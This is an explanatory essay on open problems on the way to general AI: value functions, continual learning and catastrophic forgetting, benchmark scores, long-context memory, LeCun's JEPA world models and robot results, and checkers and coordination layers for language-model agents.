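
In symbols, the value function that Sutskever would add to RL is:

V(s) = the expected final score, given the situation s that the attempt has reached

Suppose an agent has to move an online shop to a new database. The job takes 5,000 steps, and a set of tests at the end gives a score of 1 or 0. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Situation | V | Change |
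|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts | 0.40 | |
| 1,000 | It has copied the customer records correctly | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 1,200 | It has chosen software that can't handle the shop's currencies | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| 5,000 | The tests fail | 0 | −0.15 |

If 40% of attempts succeed on average, RL without a value function assigns −0.40 to all 5,000 steps of the failed attempt, including those that copied the records correctly. The changes in V also add up to −0.40, but most of the drop comes at the choice of software, and V rises during the copying. Training can therefore discourage the bad decision without discouraging the good work before it. Chess players judge their play in a similar way when they lose a piece and know at once that something went wrong.

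The difficulty is learning an accurate V. Patel reminded Sutskever that DeepSeek's R1 paper had raised this problem, because there are so many possible attempts and a model may pursue a wrong idea and then recover from it. Sutskever thought this objection showed too little faith in deep learning.

He thinks people have a very robust value function, which emotions partly supply. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A teenager who is learning to drive likewise senses straight away how well it is going and improves within about ten hours, without anyone grading each manoeuvre. (The case of the brain-damaged man, told from memory, is at most suggestive.)

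A value function, an internal estimate of how well a task is going, could do more than save computing power when an agent learns on the job. A developer who lacks one can still run another million attempts in a simulator, but an agent that handles one merger or one election can't repeat it. Without such an estimate, the agent might learn almost nothing useful from the experience.

### Better learning or a better start

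Evolution could account for part of the human advantage. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. The teenage driver starts with an excellent visual system, and Sutskever believes he himself could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, yet people learn them reliably from little data. He infers that humans may have a better learning method, one that doesn't need complicated inherited assumptions about the world.

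The inference does not quite follow, because evolution may have supplied abilities that calculus draws on, such as language, planning and a sense of quantity and space, even though it can't have prepared anyone for calculus itself. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for human learners, and tended to abandon versions that were too hard to learn. These subjects might be harder for a system with a different starting point, even if its learning method were just as good.

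The size of the human genome supports part of Sutskever's argument. Its roughly three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold less than one gigabyte, while a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. What people inherit must therefore be compact, more like a learning rule with some drives and a rough wiring plan than a store of knowledge. Evolution would have produced that learning rule too, so the human advantage can be both inherited and a better way of learning. It is unclear whether engineers can find the rule. Sutskever says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly, and that one possible obstacle is that individual neurons may do more computation than researchers assume.

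Amodei draws a different conclusion from the same comparison. A language model starts with random weights, so he places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. In his view, trillions of tokens are a one-time replacement for what evolution gave people, and it is fairer to compare a trained model with an educated adult when both face something new. He admits that the difference in sample efficiency is a real puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. Patel replies that companies would hardly pay for so many specialised training environments if their models already learned well on the spot.

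### Why new learning overwrites old

Developers could in principle update a model's weights every night. The main technical obstacle is that the same weights serve many purposes, and an update for one can damage the others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

A network with two weights can show how training on a new lesson makes a network forget an old one. The network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) give 2, which is the correct answer to lesson A. Lesson B requires the inputs (1, 0) to give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training on B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets lesson B right, but its answer to lesson A is 4. The weights 3 and −1 would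 satisfy both lessons, but w₂ didn't change because the training included no examples of A.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the usual remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples, or regenerated versions of them, into the new training. In the small network this finds the weights 3 and −1, but a large model has an enormous amount to rehearse. Regularisation restrains weights that mattered before. Its best-known form, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation from 2017, adds a penalty to the loss:

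loss = loss on the new lesson + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty pulls on w₁ as hard as lesson B does, w₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1. Protecting old knowledge this way also slows new learning. The remaining approach adds capacity for new skills, for example by training a small set of extra weights while the original ones stay fixed. Later lessons can still overwrite earlier ones within the added capacity.

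Large models retain their language ability through several rounds of training after pre-training, so developers can limit forgetting when they prepare large, varied datasets. But a record of one employee's working week is much smaller and messier, and no one has prepared it for training.

### Recent attempts to put experience into the weights

Google Research's Nested Learning, from late 2025, tries to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. Fast parts respond to the immediate context, slower parts capture patterns that last, and the deep layers stay mostly fixed. This loosely resembles the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer (the usual network design for language models) and scored higher on common-sense reasoning. It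 also beat two rival designs, Mamba 2 and TTT, at finding single facts in long texts. None of these tests measured months of learning on the job. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that the results do not solve forgetting, although they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

In on-policy self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. Suppose an assistant has spent a week with an accounting firm and learned how the firm treats refunds. The teacher is the model with the whole week in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and the training program compares the two sets of predictions at every token:

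loss = Σₜ D(p(· | task, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(· | task, week, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The y's are the tokens of the student's attempt, and D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Lowering this loss stores the effect of the week in the student's weights without making it memorise a transcript. The method needs no answer key, and it gives feedback at every token instead of one grade at the end. In his June essay, Patel also expects the method to make small, targeted changes that leave most other knowledge intact.

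Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* reports that a related method from MIT, self-distillation fine-tuning, learned new tasks more accurately than conventional fine-tuning and forgot less, but needed more computing power. Because this account is second-hand, it is little help in judging the size of the effect. Self-distillation also depends on the teacher interpreting its context correctly. If the assistant misunderstood the refund rule, training would make the mistake permanent.

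Patel's most speculative suggestion is a form of test-time training, in which a model keeps training while in use. In his version, which he calls dreaming, the model would build simulations of the work it has seen, practise in them and update its weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, shows that the principle can work. After two hours with a new Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had practised for as long, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. However, an office or a market is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

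One kind of continual learning is already in commercial use. Cursor Tab suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept, using data from more than 400 million requests a day. All of that data trains the model in the same skill. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users, since one user's sessions contain too little data for current methods. Even if that problem were solved, Goodhart expects resistance, because customers trust a model partly for behaving consistently from day to day. A model that changed with each user would also be harder to secure and test.

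### The zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure these gaps. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% would be AGI.

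| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

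The storage tests check whether a model can, for example, recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a draft novel from the day before, or produce a balance sheet in a format someone explained that week. Retrieval, scored separately, covers fluent access to stored knowledge and avoiding invented facts. Both models earned all four of their retrieval points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

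The total depends heavily on the weighting. With equal weights, a system that retains nothing between sessions can score up to 90%, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the parts together, so a single zero brings the result close to zero. Whether retention scores zero also depends on what is assessed. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and document search as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, whereas someone judging the whole product, including its saved notes, would probably give some credit.

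In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model from the past year has an official score. Models have made large gains in mathematics and reasoning since GPT-5, but these could add at most three points, because GPT-5 already had 17 of the 20 available in those areas.

### Whether a long context could be enough

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of the view that models may not need to update their weights after training. He told Patel that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and that models learn from their context much as people learn on the job, though the learning is a little weaker and shorter-term. He thinks this, together with the broad knowledge from training, may be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he is more confident that it will get most of the way there. As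 evidence, he cites programming at Anthropic, where engineers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the whole codebase in its context.

Patel replied that programming is unusually well suited to this because the codebase is already a written memory of the project. His example was a video editor who spends six months learning Patel's taste and his audience. Amodei thought a model could learn the same from past edits, viewers' comments and questions to the staff once it was good enough at using a computer, which he guessed would take one to three years. Patel had found that models did roughly a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help them improve over time as he would with an employee.

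The amount of context needed for six months of work depends on the job. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days come to about two million words, or just under three million tokens. That is close to what existing systems can process. If the model also has to watch a screen or video throughout, at a million tokens an hour, the total is about a billion tokens, which is hundreds of times larger.

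The memory a model needs grows with the length of the context, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in what is known as the KV cache. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, three million tokens would take almost a terabyte, about seven times the size of the model's weights, and every user would need a separate cache. Pre-training stores only about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, roughly 35 million times less than the cache. Newer designs compress the cache, and Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel thinks heavy compression is part of what makes human learning useful, because people keep the insight and lose most of the detail.

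Written notes take up much less space, but Patel doubts that they can convey a skill. He compares relying on them to having a student try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. The comparison is persuasive for physical skills but weaker for office work, where a page of instructions often helps the next person.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested the question more directly. Their benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each series share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only by carrying something over from one task to the next. Each system works through a series once with its memory and once without:

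gain = score with memory − score without memory

A strong model that scores 80% both ways has a gain of zero, while a weaker one that rises from 50% to 60% has learned something. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It reports that the systems often drew too much from the latest observation or failed to reuse what they had found, and that keeping the history in the context worked better than dedicated memory products. These results support Amodei's view that context is the strongest of the methods now available. They also support Patel's complaint that models still learn poorly from experience, though stronger models have appeared since.

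Forecasts about continual learning have moved closer together. In mid-2025 Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying one in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years. By June, Patel was describing how it might look at the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside a user for a week, the user would give a thumbs up, and the base model would absorb what the AI had learned.

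## Predicting the physical world and planning in it

Yann LeCun considers the ability to foresee what an action will do in the physical world most important, and a model that kept everything it learned on the job would still lack it. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris start-up that works on world models. In September 2026 he advised computer vision researchers at the ECCV conference to stop working on language models.

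### Why LeCun thinks text is the wrong starting point

Text consists of discrete symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so a language model can assign a probability to every possible next symbol. Cameras and other sensors produce continuous, noisy numbers, and nobody can list all the images that might follow the current one. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese translation of the ECCV talk, illustrates this with a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. Training a model to predict every pixel therefore partly penalises it for errors it could not have avoided.

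LeCun connects this to planning. To choose between two actions, a system needs some idea of what each would lead to. It can't predict everything in the physical world, so it needs a model that predicts what is both predictable and relevant to the choice. He thinks training on text does not produce such a model. In June he said AMI's approach could produce systems that "anticipate the outcome of their own actions", the news site Observer reported. That planning needs some kind of prediction is hard to dispute, but whether language models already learn to make such predictions is an empirical question.

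LeCun's favourite examples are a teenager and a cat. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, mostly without crashing. Car companies have billions of hours of driving recordings, including what expert drivers did, but no one has built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun accepts that some cars come close to Level 4, driving themselves under limited conditions, but he says they depend on a lot of engineering, including explicit world models, as well as imitation of human drivers. A house cat can push off walls and furniture to reach the top of a tall cupboard. Engineers can build a robot physically capable of this, but they can't make it clever enough to do it unaided.

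Evolution may explain part of both examples, as Sutskever conceded about sight and movement. The examples show that today's robots lack something animals have, but the missing part may not be a learned world model, and a language model might still be part of the system that supplies it.

LeCun's position has varied a little. In March, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him saying that LLMs would become more useful for writing code but were "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". By June he allowed that building better language models might be one path, but "kind of a slow way". He also dislikes the term "general intelligence", because people are specialists too. He would measure intelligence by how quickly a system can learn new tasks, and across how wide a range.

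### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun often compares the data a small child receives with the data used to train a language model. The figures below come from a November interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.

| | Text for a large model | Vision of a four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 to 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
| Size | about 3 bytes per token | about 2 million bytes per second |
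| Total | 60 to 90 trillion bytes | about 115 trillion bytes |

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 trillion bytes. The text is almost everything publicly available on the internet, and he estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read it. (The translation of the ECCV talk lists the child's waking time as 60,000 hours, which must be a mistake, since four years have only about 35,000 hours.) He concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

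The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the choice of unit. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the bytes repeat earlier ones. At Patel's rate of a million tokens per hour of video, the same 16,000 hours come to 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text total. People born blind also learn about the world without most of this data.

A large amount of visual data is not enough by itself either. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a video model LeCun helped develop, on over a million hours of video. That is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, though at low resolution, and the model is still far from matching a four-year-old. The comparison also applies only to models trained on text alone, and the leading systems of 2026 are trained on other kinds of data too. LeCun's disagreement with their developers is therefore mostly about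 what a model should predict.

### How JEPA learns

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent an input. A JEPA predicts the encoding of what comes next and never has to produce the picture itself. For a robot with a camera, one training step works as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns the current image into an encoding.
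2. A second network, the predictor, takes this encoding and the robot's action and outputs a guess at the encoding of the next image.
3. The encoder processes the image that the camera actually recorded next, and the training program measures how far the guess was from its encoding.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce this distance, while an additional rule keeps the encodings of different images apart.

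*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a version of the loss that, slightly simplified, reads:

loss = ‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

E is the encoder, P the predictor, oₖ the observation at step k and aₖ the action. R(E) is the additional rule, and λ sets its strength. Suppose that the encoding of a rolling ball is (3, 1), for its position and speed. The predictor guesses (4, 1), the next image turns out to have the encoding (4.2, 1), and the squared distance is 0.04. The pattern on the tablecloth is not in the encoding, so the predictor loses nothing by ignoring it. (The numbers are invented, and real encodings are much longer and rarely so easy to read.)

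Without R(E), the encoder could give every image the encoding (0, 0). The predictor would then always be right, and the loss would be zero, but the encodings would contain no information. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to driving, calls this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels avoids this problem because its targets are the camera's recorded pixels, which the model can't change.

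Developers prevent collapse in different ways. V-JEPA 2 uses a second copy of the encoder to compute the targets, instead of an R(E) term. The copy's weights follow a slow-moving average of the main encoder's weights, so training can't directly pull the targets towards a constant. *LeWorldModel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues including LeCun (2026), uses a penalty that pushes the encodings as a group towards a bell-curve distribution, so they can't all be the same point. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks and performs competitively on a range of control tasks.

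The usual JEPA predictor makes only one guess, so it is still poor at representing the uncertainty that LeCun emphasises. If a car at a junction may turn left or right, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two encodings, which may describe neither turn. A JEPA can leave out flickering light because no decision depends on it, but a driver's decisions do depend on which way the car turns. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, researchers have studied a version that represents several possible futures, but only in theory and in toy experiments. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so it can represent both turns if they are described in tokens.

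### Planning as a search

Once the predictor works, a robot can use it to plan. The user supplies a photo of the desired result, and the software looks for actions that would bring about something similar:

a* = the actions a₁ … a_T that minimise ‖P(a₁ … a_T; z) − z_goal‖

Here z is the encoding of the current image, z_goal is the encoding of the photo, and P(a₁ … a_T; z) is the predicted encoding after all T actions. The software tries many random action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, and samples new sequences around them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and starts the search again.

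Suppose a gripper is at position 2 and the goal is at position 5. The candidate moves −1, +1 and +2 would leave it at distances of 4, 2 and 1, so the next round tries moves near +2 and may find +3. The user can switch the same predictor to a different task by changing the photo, without anyone recording demonstrations of that task. If a toaster is in the way, however, the gripper first has to move away from the goal. The search must then look several steps ahead, and prediction errors grow with each step.

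### V-JEPA 2 and its successor

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. For comparison they used Octo, a model that imitates human operators and had trained on over a million recorded robot episodes. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, and these are the average success rates:

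| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for so little robot data. It also supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many candidates in each round, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos never managed to pick up and place an object.

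The success rates also reflect how much help the robot had. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, although placing a box requires grasping it first. Small samples could explain part of this, but for picking and placing, the researchers also supplied photos of two intermediate stages and switched from one photo to the next after a fixed number of steps. Choosing those stages would be a large part of the job for a robot that plans by itself. The researchers had also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

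*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photos. Meta released the system in October, with a newer encoder and a predictor of up to eight billion parameters. It was trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Given only a photo of the final state, the largest version picked up and placed objects in 27% of attempts. This is not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80%, because the setup was different and V-JEPA 2 had the intermediate photos.

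RoboJEPA's prediction error falls predictably as the computing power used in training increases. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to models of up to two billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of larger ones. In simulation, abilities appeared in a clear order. Models could move the arm after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and move it while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Avoiding an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and no model could push an object towards a target with less than about 10²².

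LeCun's architecture therefore benefits from scaling much as language models do, but it has been scaled far less. RoboJEPA's largest training run used up to 9.5 × 10²² operations, about a sixth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, so RoboJEPA's modest success rates are weak evidence against the approach. But the fitted curves are already close to the lowest values they can reach with the available data, and Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend on more varied robot recordings, which are much harder to collect than text.

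### What AMI Labs has raised and shown

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, which Observer calls the largest seed round in European history. Investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, leads the work on world models. AMI lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care as applications. Its first partner is the health company Nabla, which AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, co-founded.

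AMI has shown very little in public. LeBrun said at the start that a company built on fundamental research would not have a product in three months. LeCun gave no date for a first model in March, and in June he told people not to expect "a country of geniuses in a data center next year". In September TechCrunch ran an article headlined *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*. The robot results above come from Meta, so they are evidence for the architecture but not much evidence of what AMI has added to it.

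LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money. 雷峰网 counted four technical approaches that use the term in 2026, including video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and physics simulators from Nvidia. Investors in "world models" are therefore not always backing LeCun's version.

### Do language models already have a world model?

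An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that predicting symbols can produce a model of what the symbols describe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network only on lists of legal moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of every square from the first network's internal activity, and the probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. When they edited the activity to match a different position, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal in that position, which shows that it was using its internal representation of the board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to recover the approximate coordinates of real places from Meta's Llama 2 language models.

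Maes and colleagues also use probes to argue that LeWorldModel encodes physical quantities. If probes count as evidence for a JEPA, they should count for a language model too.

However, these internal models can be incoherent even when the predictions are good. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The best network almost always gave legal turns, but its answers implied a street map with roads that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, the results implied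 a nonsensical law of gravity.

These networks were small and trained on narrow data, so the results don't transfer directly to the models of 2026. The results matter for planning because a planner has to consider actions that are rare or absent in the training data, such as a detour. GPT-6 Astra copes with the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, but these are simple grid games, close to the discrete symbols that LeCun agrees language models handle well.

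A JEPA can have the same weakness even when its predictions are good on average. Larger RoboJEPA models predicted recorded scenes better but often planned worse in the first round of obstacle tests, where a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Planning improved reliably with size only after Zholus and colleagues trained the models with sharper images and had them predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

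### Robots built on language models

The most direct way to answer LeCun would be to build a capable robot on top of a language model. Developers of a vision-language-action model (VLA) start with a language model that also takes in images. They train it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements in response to camera images and a written instruction. Most VLAs imitate what a human operator did in similar situations and do not choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes. Their developers hope that what the language model learned from the web will help the robot handle objects and places it has never encountered.

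Black, Brown and colleagues at the start-up Physical Intelligence (2025) reported in *π0.5* that their vision-language-action model (VLA) cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Some tasks took 10 to 15 minutes. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, along with data from other robots and the web. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) pairs a VLA with a model that plans in words. In one demonstration, the robot was asked to sort some rubbish, and the planner first looked up the local recycling rules. A system that accepts only a photo of the desired result could not have started from that request.

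Both accounts come from the developers, who choose what to show. Zholus and colleagues, who have an interest in the other direction, ran π0.5 and a related model on the same type of robot arm as their own system:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | photo | 60% | 30% | 21% |
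| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | photo | 67% | 50% | 27% |

π0.5 never managed to lift an object on request, yet it picked one up and placed it in about half of its attempts. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is rare in its training recordings for this robot. If they are right, the VLA can perform the movement but fails to produce it in response to an unfamiliar instruction, which is the kind of poor generalisation that LeCun criticises. But RoboJEPA does worse than π0.5 on the hardest task, even though it is given an exact picture of the desired result. Zholus and colleagues present the VLA scores as a reference and warn against a direct comparison.

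Other researchers are already combining the two approaches. Assran and colleagues attached their video encoder to a language model and got state-of-the-art results for its size on several video question-answering tests. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which trains a VLA together with a JEPA-style model that forecasts future states. In τ₀-VLA, another system from 2026, a world model scores possible subtasks before the robot starts one. These hybrids fit the component view better than LeCun's position or the sufficiency view.

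### Results that would separate the two sides

A fair test would give a VLA and a planner with a world model the same robot, recordings, computing power and form of goal, then set them tasks missing from the recordings. LeCun's argument implies that the VLA would need new demonstrations for each kind of task, while the planner would need few or none. One suitable task is clearing the table and loading the dishwasher, which LeCun said in his ECCV talk a ten-year-old can do almost without being taught. If a VLA could do this in unfamiliar kitchens without demonstrations of the task, he would lose one of his best examples. If only the planner could do it, and more data and computing power did not help the VLA catch up, the sufficiency view would be in doubt.

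To support the replacement view, the planner would also have to work without a language model. That will be hard as long as it takes its goals from photos, because many goals can't be shown in a single photo. Thousands of different arrangements could make a room safe for a toddler, and choosing one requires knowledge about toddlers. A JEPA that learned to handle such goals from video and interaction would be strong evidence for LeCun's view. If it needed a language model to interpret the request, the language model would remain an important component.

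Researchers could also repeat the closed-streets test with both architectures, which would not require a robot or a kitchen. They would train each on the same environment, change one rule that was constant in the training data, and measure how many plans still work. This would show whether each had learned a coherent model of the environment or a large collection of familiar routes.

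## Adding memory, checking and coordination to a language model

Prediction errors grow with every step of a robot's plan, and a language model's mistakes add up in a similar way over a long job, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. In general, if each of n steps fails with probability e and one failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing the job is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right (e = 0.01) finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

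Developers can lower e by training a better model, or they can add a checker. Suppose the checker catches 90% of errors and the agent then tries the step once more. A step now succeeds if the agent gets it right at once, or if the checker catches the error and the retry works:

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

Over 100 steps, this gives a success rate of about 90%. The checker improves reliability as much as a ninefold cut in the model's error rate would, which is a strong practical argument for adding parts around a language model instead of waiting for a better one. But errors still accumulate over longer tasks, and by 1,000 steps the success rate is back down to 34%.

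### When a checker does harm

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other attempt. But a model that misread the instructions will probably misread them again. If only half the retries work, the success rate over 100 steps is 58%. A checker built from the same model may also have the same weaknesses and catch far fewer than 90% of the errors.

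Dependence between errors can also help. Suppose jobs take 100 steps and the average error rate is 1% per step. If every job has that rate, 37% succeed without a checker. If half the jobs have a rate of 2% and the other half have no errors, 57% succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step. If it rejects 5% of correct steps, and the model abandons its correct answer in a quarter of these cases, the success rate falls to 26%, which is lower than with no checker.

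Finally, the formula treats every error as fatal. A programming agent often finds its mistake when a test fails, and fixes it. But an agent that emails a customer the wrong contract can't unsend it, so checks are most valuable just before an irreversible step.

### Chang's coordination layer

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, states the component view most explicitly in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. He argues that small errors grow into large ones because of a failure of control, not a fault in the language model.

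Chang starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He agrees with LeCun that today's AI systems are all forms of System 1. He includes reasoning models because he thinks RL on chains of thought makes a model better at imitating deliberation without giving it an independent check on its conclusions. LeCun concludes that the core has to change. Chang thinks the language model is a necessary store of patterns, since deliberation needs something to work on, and that the missing part is a layer above it with four levels. The refund examples below are invented.

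| Level | What it does | In an agent that handles refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Semantic anchoring | Links the task to the right patterns in the model | Two past cases in the prompt show that refunds exclude delivery costs |
| 2. Trace–answer verification | Checks whether the written reasoning supports the answer | A judge notices that the working gives €40 but the answer says €60 |
| 3. Persistence | Records decisions and reasons, and can restore an earlier state | The agent finds that an order was a duplicate and returns to the point before it approved the refund |
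| 4. Governance | Coordinates several agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse | Two agents still disagree, so the system refuses to decide |

The third level borrows from databases, which can cancel a half-finished transaction and restore the previous state. Chang's version also stores why the system made each decision and what evidence later contradicted it. He writes that memory "does not belong in the substrate", his term for the language model. He therefore disagrees with researchers who want to change the weights after training.

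At the fourth level, several language models debate, and each has a number α between 0 and 1 for how stubbornly it defends its position. After hearing an argument of strength S, the agent updates it:

new α = α × (1 − βS)

Here β sets how quickly agents give way. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a strong argument (S = 0.6) lowers α to 0.56, while a weak one (S = 0.1) lowers it only to 0.76. Even a poor argument makes the agent a little more agreeable if its score is positive, so a long debate could end in agreement simply because it was long. To guard against this, Chang adds a judge that rejects vague or unsupported claims.

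Chang calls the whole arrangement Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence (MACI). As with AlphaEvolve, supporters of the sufficiency view could count MACI as a scaffold, though they might expect further training to make it unnecessary.

### The anchoring score

Chang measures the strength of an argument, or of any cue in a prompt, with a single score:

S = ρ_d − d_r − γ log k

- ρ_d is effective support, or how strongly the cues bring out the intended pattern. Chang estimates it by sampling several chains of thought and seeing how well they agree.
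- d_r is mismatch, or how unstable the result is. He estimates it by changing the input slightly and seeing how much the output changes.
- k is the number of anchors, such as worked examples in the prompt.
- γ sets the price of adding more anchors.

On this theory, the model compares the rule in the prompt with the habit it learned in training and follows whichever has the higher score. Chang's demonstration uses two false sums, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the question 8 − 3. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all switched from 5 to 11, treating the minus sign as a plus. GPT-3.5-Turbo still answered 5, but it answered 11 when an unfamiliar symbol replaced the minus sign, presumably because it had no habit to overcome for that symbol.

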